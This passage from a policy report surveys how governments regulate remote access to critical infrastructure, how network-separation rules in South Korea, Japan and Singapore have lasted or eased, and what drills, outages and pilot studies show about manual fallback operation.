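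The guide also distinguishes monitoring a system from controlling it. Operators often intend remote access only for monitoring or emergency changes, but they cannot enforce that limit without controls on privileged accounts. With such controls, a utility could let ten people see the pressure but allow only two of them to change it.

Safety limits how strict the checks can be. An operator who has to stop a pump immediately cannot wait for a code by text message, so the guide requires closely monitored emergency accounts that bypass the usual steps. It also recommends digital signatures over full encryption for many control messages, because an expired certificate may break an encrypted link and stop the process, while equipment can still read a signed message sent unencrypted.

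Some of the guide's advice tends to increase connectivity. It recommends gradually replacing old equipment with products that support logging, secure communication and identity checks, and these products usually have more network features than the ones they replace. It also says that most tools for detecting intruders on computers now rely on a link to the vendor's servers. It proposes an intermediate server that fetches updates and passes them inward. The control network then never contacts the vendor directly, but the plant still gains an indirect connection that it did not have before.

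The paper advises buyers to avoid products designed on the assumption that an air gap will keep them safe, because people bridge air gaps. It also warns that abruptly disconnecting a system can itself cause a shutdown or an accident.

The guide, backed by five federal bodies, gives operators an alternative to disconnecting. Previously, a water manager whose controller was on the open internet might have thought the only choices were to leave it there or send a technician out every day. The guide contains no measurements of how much the alternative reduces break-ins, and the SANS surveys suggest that few operators have fully built it. Most owners will probably still choose it, because it preserves the savings from remote work.

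### Directive 26-04 and exposed federal systems

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued in June 2026, sets how quickly US civilian agencies must fix software flaws, based partly on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. It requires agencies to identify and label every publicly exposed asset and to confirm their exposed internet addresses to CISA every three months, according to CISA (2026). Agencies then ask four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control.

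In the most urgent cases, the directive allows three days for the repair and a check for intruders. Two summaries disagree about which cases those are. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says the answers to all four questions must be yes. The security company Tenable says known exploitation and total control are enough, whether or not the system is exposed. Tenable's account is probably more exact because it draws on the directive's table of all 16 combinations of answers.

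Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. Where exposure shortens a deadline, an agency can gain time by moving the system behind a gateway, but no duty to disconnect it appears in the published summaries. A 2023 directive came closer to requiring disconnection, giving agencies 14 days to take the management pages of routers, firewalls and similar equipment off the internet or put them behind zero-trust access controls. Neither directive binds a city water department, though Inside Privacy reports that CISA encourages everyone else to adopt similar practices.

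Three days would be very little time to patch a controller in any case. The zero-trust guide explains that industrial systems often need scheduled downtime to install patches, and advises owners to isolate or restrict vulnerable equipment in the meantime.

### Pipelines, power lines and reactors

US pipeline operators have had binding rules since the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security as well as airports, issued its first directive that May and a more demanding one on 19 July. Both were emergency measures with expiry dates, and TSA has kept them in force by renewing them, according to the Federal Register.

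TSA's early version prescribed specific measures. In July 2022 the agency began requiring results instead and letting each company propose how to achieve them. One required result addresses the problem at Colonial, where an attack on the office network led to a pipeline shutdown. According to a summary by the security company TXOne Networks, companies must divide their networks so that operational systems can keep working if office systems fail, and vice versa. Their response plans must also cover separating the two during an attack.

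TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) applied to designated oil and gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities. Its successor took effect on 3 May 2025 and requires access controls, continuous monitoring and separation between office and control networks, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). PolicyRisk (2026) summarises a January 2026 notice that still describes TSA-approved security plans as mandatory. A company can meet these requirements and still operate every valve from a distant control room, because the directive separates the pipeline's controls from the office network but doesn't require the company to remove remote control.

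North America's grid standards, known as NERC CIP, are similar but more detailed. Utilities must set an electronic perimeter around their more important control systems, route all outside traffic through identified access points and refuse any connection they have not specifically justified. Remote users must connect through an intermediate machine with multifactor authentication. Since April 2026, utilities have also needed a way to detect and cut off suppliers' remote access at less important sites.

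Several of the standards' requirements apply to medium-importance systems only if outsiders can reach them over an ordinary routable network. A utility that keeps a substation off such a network avoids a good deal of paperwork, which gives some owners a financial reason not to connect. This incentive may matter more than the rules themselves, but it weakens as owners come to need data that only a modern link can carry. The standards also largely leave out local distribution lines and equipment in people's homes, where many of the new connections are.

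The rules for US nuclear plants come closest to a lasting ban on remote commands. Since 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants to protect their important digital systems against cyberattack. Its guidance describes defensive levels in which the most sensitive systems can send data out but can't receive any, typically because a data diode lets data pass in only one direction. Engineers elsewhere can read a reactor's temperatures but can't send it a command by that route. Plants don't have to follow the guidance, but each plant must follow its own approved security plan as a condition of its licence.

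A reactor can operate with a network that only sends data outward because it has staff on site day and night. An unstaffed substation with the same restriction would need a technician to visit every time someone wanted to open a breaker.

### Separation and fallback rules outside the United States

China's rules for power control systems, issued in 2014 and revised effective January 2025, also rely on one-way devices. Power companies must put a certified isolation device between the zone that controls production and the zone used for management. The control zone uses its own dispatch network, on equipment separate from the public internet. A hacker on the internet or in a company's email system therefore has no ordinary path to the breakers.

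China's grid dispatch centre sends commands to power stations and substations across the country over a dedicated network, with encryption and identity checks at each end. So the grid is highly reachable by software from outside each site, but the rules limit which networks that software can use. East Asian laws that separate government and bank networks from the internet have a different history.

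Norway puts more weight on keeping power installations running when their control systems fail. Its power-preparedness regulation allows outside connections to control systems but makes companies restrict and supervise them, with tougher requirements for the most important systems. Companies must also be ready to run their installations if the control system breaks down, which includes sending people to operate them locally. They therefore still have a reason to keep trained staff within driving distance, though they can run the same installations remotely the rest of the time.

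The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers far more organisations than any of these, including hospitals and energy, transport and water providers. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and most were late. It requires measures in proportion to the risk, including access control, supplier security, backups and plans for keeping the service going. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive lists zero trust among the basic practices that organisations should adopt, but it doesn't require anyone to disconnect equipment or keep a manual alternative. Banks and payment companies follow a separate law, DORA, which is written on the assumption that they will stay online. Since January 2025 it has required them to test their systems and manage their dependence on technology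 suppliers.

### Which suppliers may connect

Most of these rules govern how someone connects, but a newer kind is based on which country the company at the other end comes from. Makers of solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid, often keep a remote link to update software and diagnose faults. Chinese companies make a large share of the inverters sold in Europe, and some governments worry that the Chinese government could order these companies to switch off thousands of inverters at once.

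Lithuania passed the clearest restriction in November 2024. Companies from countries that Lithuania considers a threat to national security, including China, may not remotely access the control systems of solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. The ban applied to new installations from May 2025, and owners of existing ones had until May 2026 to comply.

The law allows an owner to keep a Chinese inverter and have a Lithuanian company operate it remotely. The number of reachable installations need not change, but fewer companies can reach them, which reduces the danger that one foreign manufacturer could switch off many at once.

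The threshold applies to each installation separately, so it misses small systems that are controlled together. A household system might have a capacity of 10 kilowatts, and 100,000 of those add up to 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If one manufacturer's cloud service controls them all, the combined risk resembles that of a big power station.

The Czech cybersecurity agency took the milder step of issuing a formal warning in September 2025 about equipment that sends data to China or that someone in China can administer remotely. Regulated organisations must consider the threat in their risk assessments but can decide for themselves how to respond.

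In January 2026 the European Commission proposed extending this approach to the whole EU. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their products in critical sectors, starting with mandatory removal from mobile phone networks. Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. Most equipment buyers would probably switch from a Chinese supplier and its cloud service to a European or American one.

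Each measure can remove paths to equipment, narrow who may use them, or require the service to survive without them.

| Rule or advice | Sector | Status | Effect on reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, EPA and CISA alerts, July 2026 | Water | Advisory | Narrow who may use paths; advise practice in manual operation |
| US drinking-water law, 2018 | Water systems serving over 3,300 people | Binding | None directly; requires a risk assessment and an emergency plan |
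| Water Cyber Shield Act | Water and wastewater | Bill | Would probably narrow who may use paths, depending on EPA's standards |
| CI Fortify and joint isolation guidance, 2026 | All critical infrastructure | Advisory | Ask that the service survive without outside paths for weeks to months |
| Zero-trust guide, April 2026 | All operational technology | Advisory | Narrows who may use paths |
| Directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Binding | None directly; requires a list of exposed systems and faster repairs |
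| TSA pipeline directives | Designated US pipelines and gas facilities | Binding | Narrow who may use paths; require operation to survive an office-network failure |
| NERC CIP | North American high-voltage grid | Binding | Narrows who may use paths; gives some owners a reason not to create them |
| US nuclear rules | Nuclear power plants | Binding through each licence | Remove inbound paths to the most sensitive systems; outward data continues |
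| China's power control rules | Electricity | Binding | Remove ordinary internet and office paths; keep a dedicated command network |
| Norway's power-preparedness regulation | Electricity | Binding | Narrows who may use paths; requires the service to survive a control-system failure |
| NIS2 | Most critical sectors in the EU | Binding through national laws | Narrows who may use paths; requires continuity plans |
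| Lithuania's electricity law | Solar, wind and batteries above 100 kilowatts | Binding | Removes paths for suppliers from designated countries; others may stay |
| Czech warning, September 2025 | Regulated organisations | Binding duty to assess the risk | None directly; may lead owners to drop some suppliers |
| EU Cybersecurity Act revision | Critical sectors in the EU | Proposal, January 2026 | Would remove some suppliers' paths |

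## Network separation laws and other retreats: which were reversed and which lasted

Most of the rules that governments issued after recent attacks are too new for anyone to know whether operators will still follow them in ten years, but some older retreats began at least that long ago. South Korea, Japan and Singapore cut large numbers of office computers off from the internet and have since restored some of the connections. The United States, the Netherlands and Germany gave up paperless voting machines and have not returned to them.

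### South Korea's financial firms, 2013 to April 2026

On 20 March 2013, malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator, responded with a network separation rule. Since September 2013, the rule has required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, according to The Korea Times (2024).

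The strict form of the rule requires separate cables, switches and computers. A bank clerk might look up an account on one machine and read outside email on another, so that a malicious attachment infects only the second. Customers could still pay bills from their phones, through servers that the banks left open to the internet for that purpose.

*The Network Separation Rule in South Korea* (2024), by the cloud industry lobby group ACCA, gives the fullest list of the rule's burdens. Firms had to buy two sets of equipment and commission their own software where ready-made products did not fit, and staff lost time switching between networks. ACCA also notes that South Korea spent 0.29% of its GDP on cloud services in 2023, against 0.8% in Singapore and New Zealand. But these figures cover whole economies, and Japan and Australia spent only 0.3% to 0.5%, so the comparison is weak evidence about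 a rule for banks.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Every financial firm had to comply, so there were no Korean banks without network separation to compare against.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) began to reconsider network separation well before AI models became a serious hacking threat. Song reported a review in April 2022 in *Financial Services Commission to Ease Cloud and Network Separation Regulations*. The main change of policy came on 13 August 2024, in the FSC's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry*. The reasons were mostly commercial. Software companies increasingly sold software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the seller's servers and which customers use over the internet. Most generative AI worked the same way, and financial firms with separated networks could use little of either. According to *Network separation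 rules for financial firms set for easing* (Shin, 2024), the FSC's chairman at the time said the rules had been isolating Korea from the rest of the world.

The roadmap began with temporary exemptions under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets firms try something the rules normally forbid. Firms could apply to use outside AI models and more kinds of SaaS. If that went well, they could later process real customer data this way. In the long run, the FSC wanted firms to design their own protection and pay heavier penalties if it failed.

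SaaS got a permanent exemption first. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) reports that 32 firms had run 85 SaaS programs in the sandbox since September 2023. The commission considered this enough experience to change the rule, though the figures are better evidence that firms wanted the programs than that the programs were safe.

The exemption took effect on 20 April 2026 and covers administrative and back-office work. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) lists its conditions. The Financial Security Institute, an industry security body, must screen each program before firms use it. Firms must control which devices can connect and check their own compliance every six months. They may not use the exemption for data that identifies customers or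 describes their credit.

### Why a new AI threat led to more connection

In spring 2026 Korean officials became worried about Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Mythos found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Asia Economy's *"Defending AI with AI"...Government Loosens Network Separation for Security AI*.

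The FSC responded on 22 May by loosening the separation rule rather than tightening it. It reasoned that a bank's website and payment servers have to face the internet, where an attacker with a strong model can search them for flaws. The strongest models run on their makers' servers, so the rule kept banks from using them to find those flaws first, while attackers faced no such restriction.

Some experts told Asia Economy that the new links could give attackers new routes in. Yeom Heungyeol, a professor of information security, wanted any easing to come with zero trust and several other layers of protection. Banks can also run AI themselves instead. Digital Today reports that KB Financial already used its own AI agent, along with AI from outside specialists, to simulate attacks on its systems. The case for opening the network therefore depends on how much more the outside models find than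 a bank's own.

Early results don't settle this. Financial News' *"Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) describes an interim review of the first trial, in which the models searched millions or tens of millions of lines of code within hours. The reviewers thought the flaws the models found were unlikely to lead to immediate break-ins, because other defences stood in the way. The reported results include no comparison with models run inside the banks.

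The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) sets out strict conditions. Only 49 firms were eligible, each with at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion), 1,000 staff and a chief information security officer. Experts assessed the applicants' security and AI skills. Successful firms received a no-action letter, a promise that the regulator would not penalise them for a year. They could use outside AI and SaaS only for security, and had to set up substitute controls and report what they learned to the government.

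Despite the banks' complaints, only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied, according to a member of parliament cited in October by 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*. He blamed the cost of building a system that a firm might have to switch off after a year.

The Financial Services Commission opened a second round on 3 September. It lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitted payment companies for the first time (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). That made 75 firms eligible for a round with at most 15 places.

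### The autumn breaches

Before the FSC announced the winners, hackers broke into a series of financial firms. Park (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, reports 40 incidents at 37 companies between 30 September and early November. The incidents exposed more than 473,000 records, and thieves took at least 1 billion won (roughly $0.7 million).

Two of the banks in the first round were among the victims. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers and Hana Bank on 89, according to *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026). The FSC postponed its announcement two days after its chairman, Lee Eog-won, called for faster AI defences.

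The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the new connections let the hackers in. A senior official said separation had little direct connection with the leaks. Many of the intruders got in through neglected outer systems, which firms had often put on the internet for convenience. Kookmin Bank lost data on 2,091 customers even though it was not in the first round. Supporters of separation say it may have kept the attackers away from core systems. That is plausible, but nobody has published enough about the break-ins to test it.

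The FSC chose 13 firms about a month late and turned Kookmin down for a second time, according to *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정* (서, 2026).

On 5 November Lee announced a task force to plan the replacement of the separation rule. At the same meeting he told about 580 firms to check every external connection to their systems. 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준*, reports that firms must cut unnecessary connections immediately and apply substitute controls to the rest, with the chief executive responsible. Later that month the regulator proposed that every firm find and list all its IT equipment, according to 류 (2026), in *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*. If this works, Korean financial firms will have fewer connections they have forgotten about and more that they chose to make.

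The 2013 rule is still in force in early December 2026. The main exceptions cover SaaS and the firms given one-year letters, ten in the first round and 13 in the second. Lee said in June that the government might fully lift the rule for the strongest firms by the end of the year, according to The Investor, but the task force now has until the end of March 2027 just to produce a plan. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that the FSC confirmed on 1 December that it still intends to lift the rule for firms with strong security.

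이 (2026) reports in *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* that a PwC consultant advised banks to plan in stages of three to five years. That seems realistic, and would mean the network separation rule disappears for most firms around 2030. Some of it may survive. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that regulators should keep different levels of separation for different systems instead of scrapping separation entirely.

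### South Korea's public bodies

South Korean government offices and state companies separated their work computers from the internet even earlier. After 19 years, the National Intelligence Service is replacing the uniform rule with a graded system, the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). Son explains that institutions grade their work data as confidential, sensitive or open, and apply weaker controls to the less important grades. Revised guidelines that include the framework took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Kim's *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market* (2026).

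Adoption is voluntary, but the incentives are strong. State institutions can earn bonus points in their management evaluations for using AI, which they can't use on a separated work computer. The intelligence service's security inspection used to award points for network separation and now awards them for applying N2SF.

Sorting the data is the hard part. Digital Today reports that more than 80% of the data at some public-facing agencies could count as open. But a system that holds both open and restricted files gets the stricter grade, so one misplaced restricted document can keep a whole system closed.

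Infrastructure companies are taking part. Son lists tenders from Korea Water Resources Corporation and the generator Korea Western Power. *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (Choi, 2026) names the power-sector IT company KEPCO KDN as a participant in a support programme. The framework grades office information, so these projects need not open any path to a turbine or a dam gate. They may still make the office network more exposed to the internet, and attacks on control systems usually start there.

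Separation had not made government networks safe. *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a paper from the presidential advisory body 국가인공지능전략위원회, notes that the interior ministry admitted in October 2025 that hackers had entered the government's administrative network. Officials mostly treated the breach as a reason to adopt a different kind of defence rather than to make separation stricter.

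### Japan and Singapore

In May 2015 staff at the Japan Pension Service opened infected email attachments, and attackers took personal data on about 1.25 million people. In response, the internal affairs ministry had local governments divide their networks into three zones: one for residents' records and national ID numbers, one for office work over a closed government network, and one connected to the internet. Staff in the office zone could usually view the web only as a picture of a browser running elsewhere, and software stripped risky content from incoming files.

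This separation made remote work and cloud software awkward. In 2020, during the pandemic, the ministry allowed a variant in which staff computers sit in the internet zone, with extra monitoring. A 2024 variant lets computers in the closed office zone connect directly to approved cloud services. Most municipalities kept the original layout, probably because changing it costs money and small towns have few IT staff.

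The three zones remain the basis of the ministry's guidelines, but a government panel has recommended moving towards zero trust by around 2030. All the variants keep residents' records separate from the internet. The loosening may have had more to do with the pandemic and the national push for cloud computing than with any judgement that separation had failed.

In 2016 Singapore announced that it would take the internet off public servants' work computers, about 100,000 in all, though no single dramatic breach had prompted the decision. It did so in 2017. Staff could browse on separate devices. The policy did not cover public hospitals.

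In 2018 hackers stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, along with the prescription records of 160,000 of them. This is closer to a natural experiment than anything in South Korea, because the government had separated another part of the public sector from the internet but not the health system. Ministers said afterwards that the health system should have been separated too. But the attackers were skilled and may have chosen SingHealth for its data, which included the prime minister's. An official inquiry also found weak security and slow responses by staff, so separation might not have prevented the theft.

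The health ministry cut off internet access on the work computers of SingHealth's 28,000 staff and extended the measure to other public healthcare groups. Doctors and nurses constantly look things up online, and the minister acknowledged that the change could mean longer waits for patients. By early 2019 the ministry was planning to test virtual browsers, which open web pages on a remote server and show staff only an image of them.

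It is hard to tell how much of Singapore's separation still applies. The government does not appear to have repealed it, but since 2018 it has moved many less sensitive systems to commercial clouds.

### Elections that returned to paper

Most of the voting machines that three Western countries gave up weren't connected to the internet. Election officials abandoned them more because the software couldn't be verified than because of remote access, so these cases are better evidence about how a retreat lasts than about why operators disconnect.

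In the United States, the disputed punch cards of the 2000 election led Congress to give states about $3 billion for new voting equipment and other improvements. Many states bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. Computer scientists repeatedly showed how to tamper with them, and Russian interference in the 2016 election drew more attention to the risk. Virginia withdrew its paperless machines in 2017, and a federal judge ordered Georgia to stop using its after 2019. The share of votes with a paper record rose from about 80% in 2016 to around 95% in 2020 and 98% in 2024.

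Congress helped with $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million for 2020. Counties had bought many of the machines between 2002 and 2006 and needed to replace the aging equipment anyway, so choosing paper added only a modest cost.

American elections still use computers. Scanners count most of the paper ballots, and many voters mark their choices on a touchscreen machine that prints them. The paper lets officials check the result without trusting the software. Georgia's counties did this in November 2020, when they recounted about five million presidential votes by hand and confirmed the winner.

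The Netherlands went further and gave up electronic voting machines. About 90% of Dutch voters used them in 2006, when activists showed on television that they could replace the software in a common model. The activists also picked up its radio emissions from a distance, which threatened the secrecy of the vote. The government withdrew its approval of the machines, and since 2009 Dutch voters have filled in paper ballots by hand. In 2013 an official committee recommended printing ballots by machine and counting them electronically, but the government never introduced the system nationally.

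Germany relied less on voting machines, which about two million people, some 4% of those who voted, used in the 2005 federal election. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this use had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The ruling still allows computer systems that meet this requirement, but paper ballots already meet it.

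Several features of elections make paper easy to keep. Officials need it on a few days a year at most, and can recruit temporary staff to count it. Ballots are cheap, and losing parties have a strong reason to watch the count. A court ruling helps, but the Dutch case suggests it isn't necessary. These features don't always keep voting on paper, though. Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005, and slightly more than half of its voters used it in the 2023 parliamentary election.

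### When does separation last?

| Retreat | When people bear the cost | What replaces the connection | Who can relax the rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance | Every working day | Second computers and custom software | The regulator, even for one firm at a time | In force, with growing exceptions |
| Japanese local government | Every working day | A picture of a browser | A ministry, by revising guidelines | In force, with looser variants |
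| Singapore's civil service | Every working day | Separate devices for browsing | The government, by internal instruction | Not formally repealed, as far as is known |
| US elections | Election periods | Paper, usually with scanners | States, within federal law and court orders | Paper records for nearly all votes |
| Dutch elections | Election periods | Paper and hand counting | Parliament | Paper |
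| German elections | Election periods | Paper and hand counting | Parliament, within the court's test | Paper |

Whether separation lasts depends less on how often people use the separated systems than on what they lose by being cut off. Nuclear plants run day and night, but the separation of their most sensitive systems has lasted because operators are already on site and lose very little. A bank's staff, by contrast, lose access to a growing range of software that their foreign competitors can buy.

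Separation may also last where an organization can pay to install copies of outside software on its own network. The US government does this for its classified military networks, which the armed forces have kept apart from the public internet for decades, although staff use them every day. In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of the GPT-4 language model for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. A bank could do the same with a model it can run itself, but it would have to justify the expense to shareholders.

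Breaches have not ended military separation either. In 2008 malware from a USB stick got into US classified networks, and the Pentagon banned removable drives. It partly lifted the ban in 2010 because people needed to move files, but kept the networks separate. In 2016 hackers entered South Korea's military intranet through a server that someone had also connected to the internet. The defence ministry investigated the server and kept the networks separate.

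Separation therefore seems to last when the people behind the barrier need little from outside, or when someone will keep paying for a substitute. It also seems to last better when no regulator can exempt firms one at a time. The severe consequences of a failure strengthen the case for separation, but they don't seem to be enough on their own. A bank failure can be very damaging, yet Korean regulators are loosening their rule. Where a rule has weakened, the most sensitive data has usually stayed behind the barrier longest.

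These conclusions rest on a handful of well-known cases. The three Asian cases are not fully independent, since the same shift to cloud software and AI put pressure on all of them. A retreat that failed quietly within a year or two would probably not be among these cases.

Unlike pumps and breakers, office networks also become more expensive to keep separate over time, because office workers want new outside software every year. A pump controller can run for 20 years without any, so the main cost of disconnecting it is staff.

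That cost is small at a large treatment plant that already has staff around the clock, so a separation rule could last there as it has at reactors. A government that ordered scattered, unstaffed stations offline would probably soon receive requests for exemptions like the ones Korean banks made, and might well grant them as Korea did, temporarily at first and then permanently.

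## Drills, outages and skill studies: whether manual operation still works

If nobody can run a pumping station by hand, its owner can't keep it offline for long, whatever the law requires. Evidence on how well people can still run infrastructure by hand comes from simulators, surveys and real outages, and there is much better evidence on pilots and hospital patients than on waterworks.

### How operators lose the skills they need in an emergency

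Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks the designers cannot automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over manual control requires physical skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched a screen for years may be a novice again. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

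Operators also get worse at diagnosis, because people remember best what they use often. Operators must also know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Operators can't prevent the surprise by watching more carefully, because experiments have shown that people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

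In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems relied on those manual skills, which later operators would not have. An operator who was 30 then would now be 73, past the usual retirement age.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time every shift, or training them on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general problem-solving. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little real practice. A small utility would find it hard to justify that spending.

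### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they rely heavily on automation and researchers can safely switch it off in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation.

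The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. Without the autopilot or the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments during the arrival. Only two of them ever practised flying that way.

They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the route computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Almost all could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next.

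The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that identify failed instruments. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with a lagging altimeter, but 12 then strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train them on the same few failures.

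All the pilots used automation routinely, so the study has no comparison group of pilots who didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that disuse erodes skill, but some pilots may just concentrate better than others.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) found more decay in hand-flying skills than Casner and colleagues did. In the 2016 study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies' findings are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while the 2016 study measured average deviation from the landing path, which can reveal a loss of precision before it becomes dangerous.

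At a water plant, turning a handwheel is easy to relearn. Knowing which of 40 valves to turn, and in what order, while the screen is blank is more like the navigation task. Plant operators have probably lost more of their diagnostic skill than pilots have, because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators and few water utilities could afford to do the same. But operators usually have longer to think than pilots do, because of the water stored in the tank.

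### Processes that move too fast for people

Some industrial processes leave operators no time to think. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) searched for attacks that push a process too far for the prescribed response to save it by the time the alarm sounds.

In one scenario, a water tank normally stands at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows above 100. When the water is just below the alarm level, an intruder opens the inlet fully and stops the drain. The control system checks the level only at intervals, so the water has reached 96 by the time the response begins. The response is to close the inlet and drain the tank, which is correct, but the valve takes about three seconds to close. The level keeps rising by about 1.5 units a second, and the tank overflows.

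Abbas and colleagues tested 517 such scenarios on a miniature factory and on simulated chemical and water plants with real controllers. In 392 of them, or 76%, the response came too late or caused another hazard. That share is high because their program was designed to find attacks with this outcome. Two other attack-generating programs that were not designed for this produced it 7% and 8% of the time. In the unrecoverable cases, the median time left when the alarm sounded was 5 seconds in the factory, 7 in the water plant and 18 in the chemical plant. Earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change and extra recovery steps cut the number of failures to 111.

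Software carried out the recovery steps in these tests. A person would have needed several seconds just to read the alarm, though an experienced operator might have improvised a better response than the written procedure. The timing also depends on the size of the equipment, since a town's reservoir can take hours to fill.

None of the test plants had an independent safety shutdown. Abbas and colleagues analysed a computer model of the steam boiler at a commercial fertiliser plant that did have one. In the model, recovery failed but the protection system shut the boiler down, so the attack would have interrupted production without destroying the boiler. The plant's engineers confirmed the weakness and changed their guidance so that operators step in earlier.

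When processes like these fail, the fallback has to be an automatic shutdown that works without outside connections. People may still be able to restart the equipment by hand later. Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build a process if a failure would develop within seconds, its consequences would be unacceptable, and no reliable automatic response is possible.

### Power, metal and airports without their computers

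Electricity distribution is slow enough for people to run by hand. In December 2015 hackers took control of operator screens at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The hackers had also wrecked communications equipment, and more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working. This is the best evidence that people can run a local grid by hand for weeks. The companies could do so because their crews knew how and their switchgear allowed it.

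Factories can also fall back on manual work, but with losses. After ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, its smelters kept running with more manual work, but output in the division that makes shaped aluminium products initially fell to about half its normal level. Retired employees came back to help colleagues work manually. The company estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner (around $70 million) in the first half of the year.

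In April 2025, the Canadian utility Nova Scotia Power discovered a cyberattack that cut the link between its smart meters and its billing system. The electricity stayed on, but the utility sent estimated bills for months and had to send workers to read the meters in person.

Airports can also keep going by hand, but only for some of their passengers. In September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to several European airports. Aircraft and air traffic control were unaffected, but staff at Brussels Airport checked passengers in by hand and could not handle the usual numbers. Two days into the outage, the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of the next day's 276 departures.

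### Hospitals on paper

Patients may die when a hospital slows down in the same way. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It linked the attacks to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, and compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals not under attack at the time.

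Neprash and colleagues (2026) published the final version, and Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) gives its main results. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. Looking only at those patients avoids a distortion, because an attacked hospital often sends ambulances elsewhere and so may admit a different mix of people afterwards. According to SecureWorld's account of the earlier draft, about three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die, compared with about four in 100 during an attack.

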